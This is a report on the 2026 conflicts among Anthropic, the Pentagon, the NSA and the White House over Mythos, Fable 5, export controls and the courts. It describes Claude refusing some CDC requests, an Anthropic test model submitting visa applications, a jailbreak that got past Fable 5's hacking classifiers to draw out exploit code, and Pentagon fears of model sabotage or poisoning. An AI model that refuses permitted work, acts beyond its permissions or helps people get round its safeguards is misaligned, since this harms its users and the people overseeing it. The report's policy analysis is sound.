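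The restriction on surveillance had little effect on the NSA, because its job is to spy on foreigners. The law bars the NSA and the CIA from gathering intelligence inside the United States and limits how they collect information on Americans abroad. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the agencies were therefore comfortable with the companies' limits, and that White House officials did not think they needed the Pentagon's broader standard. Depending on its wording, the carve-out could also close the gap that had worried Amodei, because a rule against using the model on Americans' data would cover records the government had legally bought.

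Anthropic's restriction on lethal weapons that pick their own targets was hardly an issue in the NSA's use of Mythos, because a model that looks for software flaws is not such a weapon. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon had also allowed offensive cyber operations before the dispute began.

These terms are a serious problem for Hegseth's first aim, which was to make Anthropic accept contract language allowing all lawful purposes. He had punished the company for refusing that language, and now the White House was preparing a contract without it for an agency in his own department. The damage is limited, however, because the contract was unfinished in May, and the August report described the NSA's access as experimental without saying whether anyone had signed. The Pentagon also did not offer similar terms for the rest of the military. When a Times reporter asked Michael in May whether Anthropic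 could do anything to regain the department's favor, he said "not at the Department of War".

Anthropic also faced a charge of hypocrisy. It had presented Mythos as a defensive tool and kept it from the public because of the harm it could do, but its engineers then reportedly went to help the NSA use it for attack. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic probably saw no conflict, because its demands to the Pentagon had always been about protecting US citizens. Anthropic had also never claimed to oppose military or intelligence work. It limited access to Mythos because the wrong people might get it, and it evidently did not consider the NSA to be the wrong people.

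That reply clears Anthropic of breaking its two restrictions, but it also shows how narrow they were. The surveillance restriction protects Americans but not people in other countries whose networks the NSA might enter with the model's help. The company's stand in February was not a broader objection to government spying.

### Whether the arrangement lasted

On 26 June the administration let more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, use Mythos 5 again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. The August report described the NSA's work with Mythos as continuing. It also quoted a Pentagon official who insisted that the order to purge Anthropic from the department was "absolute", which was plainly untrue of the NSA.

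The evidence for the following months is indirect. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation at the end of September, and that it was still in force in mid-November while Anthropic challenged the ruling. The ruling did not automatically end the NSA's access. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a policy brief for Congress, states that the surviving designation "permits" the department to remove Anthropic's products, and the NSA had been using Mythos under that designation since April. The NSA probably continued to use Mythos into late 2026, but neither the government nor Anthropic had confirmed this.

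## The White House's dealings with Anthropic

Susie Wiles, who reportedly let the NSA keep using Mythos, also held the White House's first talks with Anthropic after the ban. Her contacts with the company help show how far the rest of the administration shared Hegseth's position.

### The April meeting

Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Amodei at the White House on 17 April. A Trump adviser told Axios that everyone had been complaining about the dispute, so Wiles would hear Amodei out and "start to plot a way forward" (*Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*, 2026). Officials worried that hackers could use Mythos to break into the financial system, and the Treasury was among the agencies that wanted access to the model.

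According to Axios, both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from Anthropic's dealings with the rest of the government, and the meeting was not an attempt to settle it. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House* predicted that any deal on Mythos would leave out the Defense Department and go through civilian agencies. Neither side announced an agreement afterwards. The White House called it a "productive and constructive" introductory meeting and said it would have similar conversations with other AI companies.

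When asked about the meeting that day, Trump replied "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). Four days later, he told CNBC that "we'll get along with them just fine", according to The News International's *Trump hints at thaw with AI firm Anthropic* (2026).

Other officials disagreed about Anthropic. One told Axios that every agency except the Department of War wanted to use the company. Another complained that it was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government", and that this was working. Both thought Mythos was winning Anthropic support outside the Pentagon, where nobody had a stake in Hegseth's contract terms.

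### Executive Order 14409

Mythos also pushed the administration toward testing powerful models before their release. Trump planned to sign an executive order on this on 21 May, and the White House invited Amodei. Reuters, in the 5 June story that Gizmodo cited, treated the invitation as one of the biggest signs of a thaw, though a symbolic one. It was weaker evidence than Reuters suggested, because many other technology leaders were invited too. *Two hours that changed AI* (Axios, 2026) gives a guest list that also included Elon Musk and the heads of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Since Amodei's model had prompted the order, leaving him out would have been more significant than inviting him.

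Trump called off the signing for reasons that had little to do with Anthropic. The draft gave the government up to 90 days to examine a model before its release, while the companies wanted 14. TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order* cites reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump AI adviser, phoned the president to warn that the order would slow innovation. White House staff had thought Sacks supported it. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and that it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China, according to The Washington Times (2026).

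He signed a lighter version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409. The text, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning that its hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the NSA decides.
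2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government then choose together which partners get the model early.

The order says that none of this authorizes a mandatory license for new models. It also tells Bessent to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate the search for software flaws. Bessent had helped get the order through, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

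Hegseth's department had a large role in this process. The order directed him, acting through the NSA's director, to help design the framework with the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security. Part of his department therefore had a continuing reason to work with Anthropic. But the order did not name the company or address the ban, and a standard clause preserved every department head's legal powers.

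Anthropic said it looked forward to "collaborating" on the order. On 4 August it met officials at the White House along with OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and the companies agreed to a review framework that the administration did not plan to publish, Fortune (2026) reported. By October the government had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google under this framework, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic and the administration had reached a practical agreement on testing models before release, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over what a customer may do with a model afterwards.

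### The reported thaw and Trump's own view

Reuters also reported that Anthropic had discussed Mythos with another official outside the Pentagon, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (*Blacklisted AI company Anthropic, White House ease tensions ahead of IPO*, carried by the Financial Express, 2026). They talked about protecting banks, hospitals and emergency services from attacks carried out with AI. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters that the Defense Department was still "vigorously" defending itself in court.

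A week later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take two models offline, so the Pentagon was not the only department willing to act against the company.

Trump nonetheless spoke well of Anthropic that month after meeting Amodei at the G7 summit, according to The Next Web's *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*. In an interview released on 19 June, he said he did not consider the company a national security threat and it had "behaved very responsibly", Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reported.

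This undercut Hegseth's case. But Trump was praising the company's quick response to the export controls, and the Pentagon's designation stayed in force.

### Lutnick and Michael in September

The administration's disagreement became public in early September. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had imposed the June controls, was asked on 1 September whether he trusted Amodei. "We trust Anthropic," he said, in an interview that Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) published the next day. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side."

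Lutnick was speaking around the time of a G20 meeting on innovation in North Carolina, where he introduced Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, to ministers from other countries. Brown had helped repair relations through repeated talks with Lutnick and Cairncross. At the meeting, Brown praised a post by Trump supporting data centers.

Michael answered on X on 3 September that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at his department "and for the Defense Industrial Base", the companies that supply the military. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, took the exchange as a sign that the administration was "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic. The Defense Department did not respond to a request for comment, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

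Lutnick and Michael differed in tone, but both statements could be true. Lutnick was probably talking about the changes officials had demanded in June before letting the two models return. Anthropic had made those changes but had not accepted all lawful purposes. Michael was also right about the law, because the FASCSA designation was still in force even though Judge Lin had struck down the section 3252 designation on 27 August.

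Michael's claim was also much narrower than Trump's and Hegseth's orders of 27 February. He spoke only for the Pentagon and its suppliers, and did not suggest that Lutnick's department should avoid Anthropic.

Lutnick's praise did not mean that the White House had come to like Amodei. On 14 September, after Amodei called for companies to slow development of the most advanced models, Trump mocked him on social media. He presented Amodei as someone the government had stopped from doing "bad, or potentially bad, things" and who now acted like a "perfect little angel", according to RedState's *Trump* (2026). Despite the sarcasm, this was close to Lutnick's view, as both men claimed that the government had corrected Anthropic and that the company was now behaving.

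Ten days later, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described a memo circulating in the White House. A Trump political adviser outside the White House had written it to attack effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable giving and has ties to AI safety research. The memo named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network, although he has said he is not a member. A senior official also told Curi and Caputo that White House staff had once advised against a meeting between Amodei and the president because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

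The memo's complaints were about Amodei's politics, his associates and his warnings about AI, while Hegseth's were about the terms on which the military could use Claude. Some people in Trump's circle would probably have disliked Amodei even if he had signed the Pentagon's contract.

### The September accord and the task force

Five days after that report, Amodei sat down with Trump and other technology executives at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The other signers were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the one-page document, which calls for four layers of control:

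- Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- A committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives both sets of findings.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Executives from Microsoft and Palantir attended without signing.

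Anthropic signed on the same terms as its competitors, which would have been hard to imagine in February. Its inclusion was not necessarily a favor, because an accord on the most advanced models would have covered little without one of their leading developers. The four layers have no bearing on the two restrictions. At about the same time, the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation, so Anthropic remained banned from defense contracts even though it had become a partner in the president's safety plan.

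On 4 October, Trump named four officials to lead a task force on AI policy: Emil Michael; Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

Clayton chairs the task force and helps run its working group on the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael, a vice chair, was assigned to build a system for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other failures to the government. Michael had called Amodei a liar in February and was now setting the rules for how Amodei's company would report its mistakes. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

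On 3 December, members of the task force met the six signers and set the first deadlines. The companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists Anthropic alongside Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and gives no separate terms for it.

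### Reports that Trump might replace Hegseth

In early December, The Washington Post reported that Trump had talked with advisers about who might replace Hegseth. The names included John Ratcliffe, the CIA director; Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida; and Dan Sullivan, a senator from Alaska. Trump called the report false and unfounded and said he was very happy with Hegseth's work. NBC News had carried a similar story in early November.

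The Romanian news agency Mediafax summarized the Post's account and Trump's denial. It said the president's concern was Hegseth's unpopularity, mentioned criticism of Hegseth over the Iran war, and did not link the story to Anthropic. Even if the Post was right, its report is not evidence that Hegseth's campaign against the company had lost him Trump's support.

### How isolated Hegseth was

Hegseth was arguably isolated. Wiles and Bessent brought Anthropic back into talks, Lutnick vouched for it, Trump said it was no threat, and the White House reportedly protected the NSA's access to Mythos. By September, few people outside the Pentagon were treating the company as a danger to the country because of its contract terms.

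But if Hegseth had been alone, the White House could have told him to settle with Anthropic or withdraw the FASCSA designation. Instead, the government fought for the designation and won, and Trump gave Hegseth's chief negotiator a wider role in AI policy. Trump had also ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic before Hegseth posted his own order, so a full reversal would have meant admitting that Trump had been wrong too.

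The evidence better fits the other reading, that the administration could work with Anthropic elsewhere while leaving the military ban alone. This reading matches what both sides wanted before the April meeting and explains how Lutnick and Michael could both be right in September. The main exception is the NSA, where the White House interfered in Hegseth's department.

The Pentagon could defend this split by arguing that a supplier that might refuse a military request during an operation is a problem for a commander, but much less of one for a Treasury official looking for flaws in banking software. That argument works for the contract dispute but is harder to reconcile with Michael's March memorandum, because a government that believed Anthropic was hostile would have had little reason to seek its help in protecting banks and hospitals.

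The split also weakened Hegseth's effort to make Anthropic accept the use of Claude for all lawful purposes. That effort depended on pressure, and each agreement the company reached with another part of the government made it easier to keep refusing. He could still remove Claude from military systems without help from Lutnick or Bessent, as long as the White House left most of the ban in place.

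## The June 2026 order that took two models offline

Howard Lutnick signed the order that took Anthropic's two newest models offline in June, before he vouched for the company in September. The order arrived on Friday 12 June, a week after Gizmodo's article and three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of security organizations.

### What the Commerce Department ordered

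The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for certain exports. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night, including Americans, whom the letter did not restrict. Its other models kept running.

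The government intended the order to take the models offline. A US official told Axios that Lutnick called Amodei at Trump's direction to warn him that the letter was coming. Amodei called back that night after realizing that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a license when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick cited that risk in the letter, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*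 (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed, but gave no details of how the models might reach those services.

An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the 2018 power. Lawyers doubted that it applied. Someone abroad who sends Fable 5 a prompt gets back an answer, but not the model's code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress.

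The department's best reply is that foreign labs can copy much of a model's ability by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself had often warned about this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the department's argument weak, because the export rules do not treat the release of a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

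No court decided the point. Legion, a legal software company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, saying the shutdown threatened its survival. It dropped the case after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

### The flaw that Amazon reported

Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has extra safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block risky questions about hacking and pass them to a weaker model. A way around the safeguards, called a jailbreak, could in principle give any Fable 5 user the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted organizations.

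Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, believed they had found one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the problem to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The two sides disagree about what happened next. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and would not explain the threat. Officials said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to act. A source close to the company told Axios that it never refused to resolve the issue (*They screwed us*, 2026). But Anthropic did tell the government that the issue was minor. According to a Politico report cited in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan,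 2026), Amodei argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow.

On the technical question, Anthropic seems to have been right. Amazon had prompted Fable 5 into finding flaws in software and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic was testing its own product, but outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

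The administration had a better argument, which did not depend on how serious this jailbreak was. In April, Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous for the public. In June, it offered the public a model with the same underlying abilities, behind safeguards that it admitted could not be perfect. An official told Axios that rival models were not a comparable threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. On this view, even a harmless jailbreak is a warning, since the next one might not be harmless. The weakness in this argument is that the government had known about the release. Anthropic had notified officials several times, and people close to the company said officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved it.

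Officials were also worried about China. The White House said it had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said this was a global telecom company, and that Anthropic had revoked its access without needing a threat. Semafor then reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not learn what the evidence was. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. Still, a fear of Chinese access would explain a letter about foreign military intelligence better than Amazon's report does.

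### Hegseth's "forever" post

The next day, Hegseth wrote on X, "Three months ago, @DeptofWar kicked @AnthropicAI out of our building—forever," adding, "Every passing day proves why that was the right move." The Hill's *Hegseth, White House allies intensify attacks on Anthropic* (2026) quotes the post in full.

The post was factually wrong. Hegseth's department was still in the middle of its phase-out and the NSA was using Mythos, as Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026) explained. X users attached a note to the post calling it "not accurate or truthful".

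"Forever" also conflicts with Hegseth's first aim, that Anthropic accept all lawful uses of its models. If the expulsion was permanent, the company had nothing to gain from giving in. Michael had said much the same to the Times in May, so by June the Pentagon's leaders seem to have abandoned that aim, at least in public.

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, made a more detailed attack the same day. He wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly". He accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). But he also said the government valued Anthropic's technology and wanted Fable 5 back once the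 company had fixed the flaw. Hegseth, by contrast, treated the order as proof that Anthropic deserved to be out for good.

Unnamed officials were angrier. One told Axios that Anthropic had "screwed us" and that officials who had wanted to give the company a chance were now questioning that. Officials also disliked that Anthropic had chosen an outside expert they regarded as a "radical Democrat" to defend it.

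### How the order ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, while Tom Brown talked to Lutnick and Cairncross. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to show it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, said Anthropic's changes were not good enough and asked for more.

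The government then reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and could give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The exemption covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when the department lifted the controls on both models. Public access returned the next day.

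In exchange, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised the government:

- earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release;
- prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
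- staff and computing power for joint research on AI security;
- help in developing a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic had already done some of this work for nearly two years. The new classifier was the most concrete concession, and its main drawback was that it would block harmless requests from programmers.

### A separate cause, or part of Hegseth's campaign

The documented chain of events runs from Amazon to Bessent, then to Trump and Lutnick. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* names Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick among the officials who tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon fight was "completely unrelated", and Sacks also denied a link, though both had an obvious reason to do so.

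Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, gave better evidence to a House committee in July. He said there had been no interagency review and that letters of this kind do not need formal Defense Department approval, S&P Global (2026) reported. So Hegseth did not have to agree to the order, though he could have encouraged it informally. Kessler also insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's assessment of the risk.

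The terms on which the order ended suggest, more strongly than anyone's denial, that officials did not mean the shutdown to help Hegseth. They had great leverage for nearly three weeks and could have demanded that Anthropic drop its two restrictions. But the published terms concern jailbreaks and testing, and none of the accounts of the talks mentions a demand about military use.

The one documented link to Hegseth's department is the NSA's part in judging Anthropic's fixes. That was an ordinary job for the agency, which knew Mythos well and had a testing role under the June executive order. The agency also had reason to want the matter settled, because parts of it had lost access to Mythos 5.

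The case for linking the order to Hegseth's campaign rests mostly on suspicion, though the suspicion is reasonable. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not explained why it singled out Anthropic, and that the Pentagon's earlier designation led some people to suspect targeting. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) found the timing suspicious and pointed to Hegseth's post. Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, told Breaking Defense that even if the security concern was legitimate, the order "smacks of an ongoing vendetta". Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or just reflected extreme hawkishness.

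The government treated a competitor more gently. OpenAI, which had just seen what happened to Anthropic, limited the release of GPT-5.6 that month after a request from the administration, with no order or 90-minute deadline. This suggests officials worried about powerful models in general, but it does not show that they would have been as harsh with another company.

The order most likely had a separate cause from the earlier quarrel. The quarrel may have made the order harsher, because officials who already found Anthropic difficult were less inclined to believe its claim that the flaw was minor. Hegseth later used the order in his campaign, but there is no evidence that he caused it.

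### What the order meant for the thaw

The order set back Anthropic's relations with the government more than another attack from Hegseth would have, because it came from the officials who had been easing tensions. Bessent had helped to reopen talks with Anthropic in April. In June he received Amazon's warning, and Politico reported that he told Amodei on one of the calls that he was making a bad decision. Reuters correctly reported on 5 June that relations with parts of the government were improving, but a week later those same parts shut down Anthropic's best products within a day.

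Relations then recovered quickly. While Fable 5 was still offline, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce". The truce depended on Anthropic's cooperation, which was easier to give than in February because the company wanted better safeguards against hacking anyway.

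Hegseth gained little from the episode. Anthropic did not agree to let its models be used for all lawful purposes, the order did not cover the older Claude models in military systems, and contractors lost only two new models for less than three weeks. The episode gave his lawyers something to cite, but Jessica Tillipman, the procurement expert, told Breaking Defense that either side could use it. The government could argue that Anthropic was risky, and Anthropic could argue that the government was singling it out.

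The order also rested on a different fear from the Pentagon's. Michael's March memorandum warned that Anthropic might sabotage or withhold a model that American forces relied on, while Lutnick's letter warned that the models might be useful to America's enemies. A jailbreak of Fable 5 was not evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anyone, and American users suddenly lost a model in June because of a government order, not because Anthropic withheld it. Hegseth could still answer, with some justification, that in both cases Anthropic had trusted its own judgment over the government's on a question of national security.

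### Restricting a model and depending on it

The June order is not evidence of whether the government needed Anthropic. A government can restrict a technology it depends on. Export controls exist largely to keep valuable technology from rivals, and the United States has used the same kind of letter to limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But officials would also want to keep a dangerous model from foreign spies even if no American agency used it.

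Defense One reported that losing Mythos 5 could disrupt some of the NSA's work, and a US official said the agency's red teams had lost access to Mythos. The administration accepted this for about two weeks, which suggests that it could manage without the newest model for a short time. It is weaker evidence that the administration could manage for longer, especially as other parts of the agency may have kept earlier versions.

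Although Mythos 5 is the more dangerous of the two models, the government let it return first, to selected American organizations that protect critical systems. Officials evidently thought these organizations were safer with it than without it.

Shortly before the shutdown, a presidential memorandum told agencies to end contracts with AI companies they considered uncooperative. It did not name Anthropic, and it allowed waivers where a contract was "necessary to responsibly steward United States national security". The waivers are more direct evidence about need, because they show that the White House expected some agencies might need a company it wanted to punish.

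## The California ruling against the Pentagon

Two courts ruled on what Trump and Hegseth had done to Anthropic in February and March, but no court ruled on the June export order. Anthropic sued the Pentagon, Hegseth and many civilian agencies in the federal trial court in San Francisco on 9 March. It asked Judge Rita Lin to block Trump's order to all federal agencies, Hegseth's post of the same day with its ban on contractors, and the section 3252 designation. The other court, the D.C. Circuit, considered the FASCSA designation.

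### The March injunction

On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until a court decides the case. According to Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic*, she found in a 43-page opinion that Anthropic would probably win on all three legal theories she considered, and called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it.

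The injunction restored the situation before Trump's order. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and Lin (2026) wrote that the department could still lawfully switch to other AI providers. She delayed the injunction for a week so that the government could appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The Justice Department filed its notice of appeal on 2 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026), but never asked for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and the Ninth Circuit accepted this in late April, according to MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026).

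### The evidence behind the designation

Both sides asked Lin for summary judgment, a ruling that a judge can make without a trial when the parties have no real dispute about the facts that matter. In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff (2026) described the main question at the 30 July hearing as whether the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a risk in order to punish it for protected speech. Lin answered yes on 27 August, in a 59-page order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

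Courts judge a government decision mainly on its administrative record, the documents that officials relied on when they made it. Lin called this one "slim". The entire rationale came from a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael wrote on 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The only supporting document from before the announcements was a contractor's preliminary report on Anthropic, dated two days after Hegseth's ultimatum. Lin found no evidence in that report of the risks the Pentagon claimed.

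The government also relied on three incidents:

- In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Nothing in the record suggested that the CDC suspected malice.
- An Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software vendor. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities or objected on moral grounds, and Michael identified no attempt to stop the use.
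- Amodei sharply criticized the Pentagon and OpenAI in an internal memo, which leaked to the press. The article about it appeared on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, so it could hardly have been a reason for it.

### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

Michael mainly warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector. They said that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test the model before installation, giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and people. Once installed, the model stays fixed, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model rather than patch the old one like ordinary software, and the new model goes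 through the same tests before the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

Claude Gov does include a tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything.

The government offered no evidence against this account, and its position shifted. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

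The remaining fear was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tested every version and decided when to install it. The Pentagon had also been auditing its existing Anthropic software for tampering, and did not claim to have found any.

These findings are the most damaging part of the ruling for the Pentagon, because a supplier's ability to switch off a model mid-battle would have been the best reason for acting so fast. They do less to address the worry that a model could refuse a lawful task because of how Anthropic trained it, without anyone touching it after delivery. The CDC had run into a mild version of this. Testing should catch many such refusals, though perhaps not one that appears only in an unusual situation.

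### Retaliation against speech

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same even without that speech.

The government argued that the dispute was a contract negotiation and involved no protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Amodei had been publicly debating how far the government should go in using AI for war and surveillance. The government did not dispute that its actions had a discouraging effect on speech. Trade associations and 38 employees of major AI companies had filed briefs saying that others in the industry now feared similar treatment.

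Lin relied mostly on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump had called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Michael's memorandum cited Anthropic's hostility in the press and said the company had "opted to publicly spat" with the department. Trump and Hegseth also acted the day after Amodei published his refusal, and announced the punishment on social media before anyone had prepared the formal findings.

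The Pentagon replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this for two reasons. The Pentagon had accepted the usage restrictions for two years while praising Claude and granting Anthropic security clearances, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government had also written in a court filing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, which Lin took as an admission that signing would not have protected the company.

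That last inference is weaker, since Hegseth had made signing the way to avoid the designation. His threat is also a problem for her account, because he made it on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and demanded a contract term rather than silence. The D.C. Circuit later sided with the Pentagon on this point in the FASCSA case, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Lin answers that Amodei had been making his case in public since January, in an essay and then an interview with The New York Times.

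The government was probably motivated by both the contract terms and Anthropic's speech. Michael's memorandum lists the contract terms before it mentions the press. But once Anthropic had shown that speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have imposed the same punishment over the contract terms alone. A refused contract is a much better explanation for the Pentagon looking for another supplier than for a government-wide ban.

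Lin also considered a more lenient test, which gives the government more room to respond to speech by its own employees and contractors. She ruled that it did not apply, because telling private companies to shun Anthropic went far beyond managing a contract, and that the government would have lost under it anyway. At the hearing, she had asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

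### No chance to respond

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking away a person's liberty or property without due process. Damage to a person's reputation triggers this protection only if the government has also removed a legal right, a combination lawyers call "stigma-plus". The court then weighs the harm to the person, the risk of a mistake and the government's reasons for skipping the usual steps.

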